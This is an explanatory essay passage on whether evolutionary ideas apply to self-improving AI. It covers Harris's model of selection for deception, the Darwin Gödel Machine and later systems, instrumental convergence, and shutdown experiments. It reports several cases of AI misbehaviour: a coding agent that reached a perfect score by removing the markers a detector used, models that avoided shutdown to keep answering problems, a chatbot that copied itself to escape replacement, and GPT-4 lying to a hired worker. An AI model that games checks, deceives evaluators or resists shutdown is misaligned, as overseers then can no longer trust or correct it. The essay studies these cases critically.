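In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. It follows from the Price equation if the trait in question is fitness itself. When successors are exact copies of their parents,

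change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. In the earlier population of cautious and bold agents, with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. Mean fitness therefore rises by about 0.009 in the first generation.

The theorem fails if successors differ appreciably from their parents, because the transmission term of the Price equation is then not zero. In this example, mean fitness would fall if successors' fitness were on average more than 0.009 below their parents'.

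The fittest design may then lose to one whose successors are more likely to work. Suppose one design leaves an average of 2.0 successors, half of which work, and another leaves 1.5, nine tenths of which work. The first only replaces itself, while the second grows by 35% per generation. Biologists have confirmed this effect in experiments with viruses. They call it "survival of the flattest" because the winner sits on a broad plateau, where most nearby variants also work, instead of a narrow peak.

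### Harris's tree of programs

Harris replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. A program suggests possible successors, each with a certain probability, and no program appears twice. People can't control what a program suggests, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. People therefore still select among programs as breeders do, though they no longer design anything.

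Such a population is not guaranteed to improve. If each program designs one successor slightly worse than itself, people will have only worse and worse programs to choose from.

A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

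For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A's lineage doubles once and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1, while B's is 1.2. Although A starts with the higher fitness, B's lineage overtakes A's in the fifth generation and makes up 94% of their combined population by the twentieth.

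A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. So branches whose exponent falls below the original program's shrink to a negligible share, even if they look successful for a while.

Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and only ever copies itself. Because a good program's locked copies can't deteriorate, they eventually crowd out everything worse. A company could approximate this by running old models unchanged alongside new ones, though companies usually retire the old ones.

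A weaker condition is that every program has some minimum probability of designing a successor as good as itself. This guarantees much less. If that minimum is 1%, long-run average fitness could be as low as 1% of the reachable maximum.

High average fitness also doesn't make a population safe. Harris points out that a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others are near maximum fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can remain common, because a very successful new program can produce enough offspring to outnumber all the older locked copies even if most of those offspring are failures.

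### Selection for both ability and deception

Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two evolve independently. Under the locking conditions, selection pushes both to their maximum.

The table shows how this works for four designs that start out equally common and copy themselves exactly:

| Design | Fitness from ability | Fitness from deception | Total | Share after 10 generations | Share after 30 |
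|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Less able, deceptive | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| More able, honest | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| More able, deceptive | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 58.5% | 91.1% |

Over 30 generations, the more able designs grow from 50% of the population to 99%, and the deceptive ones from 50% to 92%. Ability matters more here, but deception still spreads because the fittest design has both traits.

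The result holds only if deception increases fitness. As with the agents that cut corners, enforcement can reverse it. Here, honesty would spread instead if evaluators caught and withdrew a tenth of the deceptive designs in each generation. Harris's theorem also doesn't specify how long the process takes, which could be hundreds of generations if deception adds little to fitness.

### Where do objective criteria exist?

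Harris suggests that people should allocate computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that an AI gains nothing by deceiving a human judge. He accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the task.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting this standard. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Software can also measure how fast code runs, and the next day's weather shows which forecast was more accurate.

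It's much harder to find an objective criterion for whether a model gives honest advice or is safe to release. Developers could grade honesty on questions with known answers, but a model might then learn to be honest only about such questions. So Harris's remedy works much better for abilities than for the traits that make self-designing AI worrying.

Even an automated test, with no human judge to fool, can reward the wrong behavior. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

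### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population could adapt after its environment changes. As in Brennan and colleagues' model, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members taking an action matches the probability that the action pays off. In the main example, the probability that one of two actions pays off jumps from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already follows the new best strategy, and the rest follow the old one.

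- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its descendants inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, agents also create variants of themselves before learning. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best.

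Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by the growth a population loses because it doesn't behave optimally. If an action pays off with probability p and a share f of the population takes it, the loss is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

At the start this is about 0.08, or roughly 8% of growth per generation. The average number of generations needed to reduce the loss was:

| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
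|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of initial | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% of initial | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% of initial | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts rare. With a growth advantage of 0.08, the better lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. After that, the loss shrinks at a long-run rate of 0.16 per generation, not far below the Lamarckian rate of 0.21. The agent-directed rate is 0.82 with a single variant.

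Learning can be slower than selection. If each generation closed only 1% of the gap, Lamarckian evolution would take 223 generations to remove 99% of the loss, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is an improvement, though of uncertain size. Real attempts at self-improvement often fail, so the agent-directed figures are probably too optimistic.

Agents that adapt quickly can also adopt the wrong behaviour quickly. Suppose the best share is 60% but the evaluator's target is 55%. The agents approach 55% as fast as they would have approached 60%, and creating more variants only gets them there sooner. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the lineage that kept the right behaviour still grows faster. But its advantage is then only about 0.5% per generation, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one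 in 10,000 to half the population.

Even this slow correction works only if how much a system gets copied depends on its real results. If people allocate computing power using the same faulty evaluation, selection reinforces the error.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

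Each agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the code around it, which includes its tools, instructions and working methods. An agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The resulting agent goes into an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The researchers chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not change either.

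After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Improvements included editing parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These changes also helped when the agent used a newer language model, so their benefit wasn't limited to the original model.

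The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents. Keeping only agents that outscored their parents would have ended that lineage early. Harris likewise notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for long-term success.

### Successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have since changed how such systems choose parents, how agents learn from one another and how they improve themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by their descendants' results as well as their own. It would usually choose an agent that solves 50% of tasks but whose descendants average 65% over one that solves 60% but whose descendants average 40%. This criterion is a practical counterpart to Harris's lineage exponent, though it counts past successes on a test rather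 than long-run growth.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets an agent that has failed a task study how an agent from another lineage attempted it. The agent tries to learn from the attempt rather than copy the other agent's code. Harris's tree rules out this kind of exchange. If such exchanges become common, a useful or harmful trait could outlast the lineage in which it arose.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents also edit the procedure that tells them what to improve, which people wrote in the original system. Researchers still controlled the tests and the choice of parents in the main experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does AI research and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on data the agent can't see.

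| System | Test | First agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| AIDE² | Grade on AI research tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 |

These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method is best. The 0% for predicting acceptances is also misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. An agent designed by people scored 63%.

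AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. By the end, its agent scored higher than the 0.749 achieved by an agent that people had developed over two years. It also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, in 12 of 38 cases instead of 21, although nobody had selected for that. One change repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single case failed. This was helpful, but an agent that can repair its own test might also be able to weaken it.

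For self-improvement to accelerate, improved agents would have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of further rewrites. Its three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the agent developed by people was in charge. Three runs are too few to tell whether either agent was better at the task. Hyperagents did learn ways of improving agents that carried over to a new field, such as keeping a memory of past attempts, but this doesn't establish that self-improvement accelerates.

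### Does self-design end selection?

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would no longer be blind if AIs planned their own evolution. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a stronger claim, that a good designer hardly needs selection. The paper's system, ELITE, makes several modified versions of an agent, inspects their code and combines the compatible ideas in one successor, without using test scores to decide what the successor inherits.

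ELITE raised an agent's score on 60 tasks from a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3% but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. Since each ELITE agent has at most one lasting successor, almost all the improvement belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. But some selection remained, because automatic checks discarded versions that didn't work, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed these checks.

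Lo and Zhao include natural selection in all three of their mechanisms, but its influence fades when learning works well, because every lineage then behaves in nearly the same way and selection has few differences to act on. This weakens the usual reply that designers still compete.

That depends on the designers having the same target. They might all learn to write excellent code and still differ in how much computing power they seek or how readily they accept being shut down. A designer can choose its successor with great foresight, but this doesn't determine which designers get more computers. If people decide that, the process is still breeding, but if nobody does, selection among designers is blind even though every design is deliberate.

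This kind of selection could be slower than design. A lineage with a 5% advantage, like the AIs that pretended to be tame, would need about 94 generations to grow from 1% of the total to half. In Lo and Zhao's example, agents that direct their own adaptation need about six generations to remove 99% of the loss. So selection among designers would probably matter most for lasting differences that the designers don't want to remove.

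AIDE² averaged one rewrite every two hours, so software could go through 94 generations quickly. Acquiring computing power takes longer because someone has to buy or build the computers.

A designer with foresight could also respond to competition before selection acts. If an AI expected ruthless lineages to win, it could design a ruthless successor straight away, much as Anthropic gave up its pause commitment partly because of what it expected rivals to do. Unlike organisms, designers could instead agree not to build such successors, but each would need a way to check what the others were building.

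## Are evolutionary analogies wrong for designed machines?

Some critics think most comparisons between AI and evolution are weak because machines were not shaped by a struggle for life. For example, an AI that built a ruthless successor because it expected ruthless rivals would be acting on a plan rather than an instinct. These objections work best against particular claims, since a comparison can fail for one trait and hold for another.

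### Intelligence without a struggle for life

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals, but it doesn't create a wish for power "any more than horns do". Natural selection built the goal of survival into animals' nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

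Zador and LeCun point to other intelligent animals, such as Asian elephants. Females live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show the same for a drive to survive, since females also try to stay alive. Natural selection also has some part in the history of AI, because language models learn from text written by humans, who evolved, and much of that text is about people trying not to die.

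*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as writing that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), Pinker disputes the forecasts of the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

### Survival as a means to other goals

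The usual reply is that an AI can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. In a talk about the paper, he described a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, and said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources.

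He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected every sufficiently advanced AI to have them unless its designers counteracted them. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich's paper does not address. It applies to any system that pursues a goal and can foresee what could get in the way, even if the system has no ancestors or rivals. So even if Zador and LeCun are right about instincts, they could be wrong to conclude that a takeover is unlikely.

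Omohundro mentioned evolution as one of two pressures that make agents more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and pays a dollar for each move to a city it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started and three dollars poorer. Rivals in a market or an ecosystem can exploit a loop like this. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for and remove all such loops in itself, and so pursue its goals more consistently than any animal does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) doubts arguments of this kind, although he thinks instrumental convergence contains "an element of truth".

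### Useful goals and pursued goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the case for instrumental convergence by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the resources in the world to make sure that nobody can stop them.

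In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad explains how both can be right. He separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and obeying a shutdown request at 3. It will resist if that raises its chance of finishing by more than 30 percentage points. If it values obedience at 12, it will never resist. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect the value of finishing to matter, but it doesn't determine the value of obedience, which depends largely on training. So even an argument that doesn't need evolution depends on which motives training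 selects.

Alex Turner and colleagues tried to make the argument mathematical in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves only one option. For example, suppose an agent can choose any of three permanent outcomes if it stays on, and shutdown is a fourth. If its values are random, it prefers shutdown to the other three in only a quarter of cases.

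Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave the network. If Dreamland has ten states, the same counting method predicts that ten agents in thirteen will choose it. A sensible agent would probably see that the ten states are much alike and treat them as one. The number of states is then a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the original argument. Developers also don't give AI systems random values.

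Others have reached mixed results. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that agents with random desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and leaving their options open, but he gives no better than even odds that such an agent would promote its own survival. Tarsney shows that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals, since a large budget helps with some goals and a laboratory with others. We can say so when one option offers nearly absolute power, because the agent could then achieve almost anything the other options offer. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about the extremely powerful agents that people worry about than about ordinary ones.

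### Do current models resist shutdown?

An AI with something like an animal's survival instinct would resist shutdown whether or not it had work to do. If it resisted only to finish its work, it should stop resisting when shutdown no longer conflicts with its instructions. Existing experiments fit the second explanation better.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the most comprehensive of these experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to answer more problems in 88–95% of cases. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else,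 Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them. An animal with a survival instinct would be unlikely to resist less after learning that it was about to be killed. The resistance seems to have occurred because it was unclear which instruction took priority. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise attributes this kind of behaviour to goals, tools and awareness of the situation, not to an instinct.

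These results support Zador and LeCun on instincts and partly support Omohundro, since models did sometimes resist shutdown when it interfered with a task. But Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems. The experiment can't show what a model would do if it had strong goals of its own and a realistic chance of success.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton draws a stronger conclusion. In a 2025 lecture he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and said that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters". Hinton replied with Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will see that it has to survive to do what we ask.

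Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told Quanta Magazine that real self-preservation can't begin as a means to something else. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so everything it does matters to it, whereas a chatbot's words have no effect on what the chatbot is. The point about chatbots is mostly true of a model in use, but during training a model's answers determine how its weights change. An AI that resists shutdown only to finish a report also poses the same problem for the person trying to switch it off as one that fears death.

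### Spandrels

The shutdown experiments also show how easy it is to invent an evolutionary explanation for behaviour that has a simpler cause. Biologists had a famous debate about such explanations, in which *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) criticised those who assumed that each trait of an organism exists because it was useful. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote the paper with Lewontin, whose three conditions underlie the case for selection among AIs.

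Gould and Lewontin's title refers to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the domes of St Mark's in Venice. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, though the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. They thought that many biological traits were also by-products. The human chin, for instance, may result from how two parts of the jaw grow. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, biologists made up another.

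Dennett later replied that builders have other ways to support a dome, so the architects may have chosen this one partly because it left good surfaces for mosaics. Stories about usefulness can also be tested. Biologists used kin selection to predict that honeybee workers would eat one another's eggs, and experiments in the late 1980s confirmed it. The paper's lasting lesson is that such stories need more evidence than their plausibility.

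AI has spandrels too. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Wanting keys was a byproduct of learning to open chests, but someone who saw only the finished agent might suppose that training had rewarded hoarding.

A comparison without selection helps to tell the two explanations apart, as the random removals did in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

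A harmful by-product can do as much damage as a trait that selection favoured, but the remedy is different. If an AI is copied more because it deceives customers, honest versions will keep losing until somebody changes the incentives. If the deceit is a side effect of training, the developer may be able to remove it with little loss. Most of the false claims in the sales pitches in El and Zou's study seem to be side effects of this kind.

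### The dispute over human sociobiology

Lewontin was also a leading critic of sociobiology. He and Gould were among those who signed a public letter against Edward O. Wilson's book in 1975, and in 1984 he published *Not in Our Genes* with Steven Rose and Leon Kamin. This criticism is consistent with his work on natural selection, because his conditions determine whether a population can evolve by selection, not which of its traits selection produced. People who cite those conditions to show that AI systems will become selfish are making a kind of inference that he spent years attacking.

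According to the philosopher Robert Wilson, critics of sociobiology thought that it relied on superficial categories of behaviour. He agrees that it was naive to look for "rape" in other animals to understand it in humans. Two behaviours can share a name without sharing a cause. The term "self-preservation" carries the same risk, since it covers both a gazelle running from a lion and a model that continues with its maths problems.

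Critics also objected to the idea that genes fix social behaviour, because it made existing social roles look inevitable. Sociobiologists could reply that people can change a behaviour even if natural selection explains it. Dawkins, for one, urged people to rebel against their selfish genes. Likewise, even if competition favours selfish AI systems under today's rules, stricter enforcement could reverse that.

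### The people in the story

Biological language can also affect whom the public blames. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugent (2025) examines how researchers on evolutionary computing, artificial life and existential risk use evolutionary terms. She argues that these terms encourage people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous beings, sometimes as a new species. She wants researchers to consider the limits of such comparisons and to work with other disciplines against misinformation.

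Stories about autonomous machines can leave out the people who set them up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine found that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, given it an account and a credit card, and told it to call itself Mary Brown. They also reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did come up with the excuse about its eyesight.

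Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, argues that intelligence doesn't imply agency and that AI extends human agency. She defines intelligence as the capacity to act appropriately, and in real time, in response to a perceived environment. Whether an action is appropriate depends on a goal, and an AI's goal comes from its makers. A calculator does arithmetic without goals of its own. When someone searches the web, the search engine does something highly intelligent, but the person searching is the agent.

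That description fits a search engine better than a modern agent, which may take hundreds of steps that nobody individually requested. The OpenAI agents that joined the intrusion at Hugging Face were hardly extending anyone's wishes. But Bryson's view still helps assign responsibility, because OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the agents.

The evolutionary argument also depends less on agency than critics sometimes assume. Tierra's parasites had no agency, yet they spread and harmed their hosts. An account of selection can also acknowledge people's role by naming whoever decides what gets copied. "The company keeps the version that people use longest" describes the same process as "AI is evolving to be addictive," but it names the company that does the selecting.

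### Biologists' complaints about loose language

In Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), the biologist P. Z. Myers complained that AI advocates in an online conversation were using concepts from evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Other biologists, including Müller, Szathmáry and Rainey, apply evolutionary theory to AI themselves. Eliot Bush, a professor of computational biology and evolution, drew warnings and advice about AI from human evolution in Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* (2023). So biologists as a group don't reject the analogy, but they have reason to object when people use it carelessly, as when Hendrycks reversed Hamilton's rule.

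Replacing a biological word with its definition often exposes the problem. For example, "the model evolved to deceive" implies that there were several variants and the deceptive ones left more successors. If a developer trained one model once, "the model learned to deceive" is clearer.

### Tests for a sound analogy

These criticisms suggest three tests for any comparison between AI and evolution. First, the process that produced the trait in organisms should also be at work in the AI. Second, whoever makes the comparison should name the unit of selection, the thing that varies and gets copied, which could be a model, a prompt or a habit within one network. Third, the comparison should lead to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

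One claim that holds up well is that user ratings breed flattery in AI models, much as Darwin's dog owners changed the pointer without intending to. In both cases people favour the variants they like, and those become more common. Selection could act on two units, which are best kept apart. One is the habit of answering, which training strengthens within a network, and the other is the version of the model, which the company chooses for release. The claim also predicts that a model trained on ratings will flatter more than an otherwise identical model trained without them. This prediction is risky because users might have preferred blunt answers. The GPT-4o episode fits it, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so a proper test would repeat the training with only the ratings left out.

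At Davos in January 2026, Harari said that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and presented this as a lesson of four billion years of evolution. The analogy is weak. Natural selection favours deception only where it improves reproductive success, and even the robots that learned to hide their food never hid it completely. In the GPT-4 story, no variants competed and nothing was copied for having lied, so there is no unit of selection. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a defender could say of any honest AI that it doesn't yet want to survive.

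A testable version would be that deceptive AI agents get copied more than equally capable honest ones.
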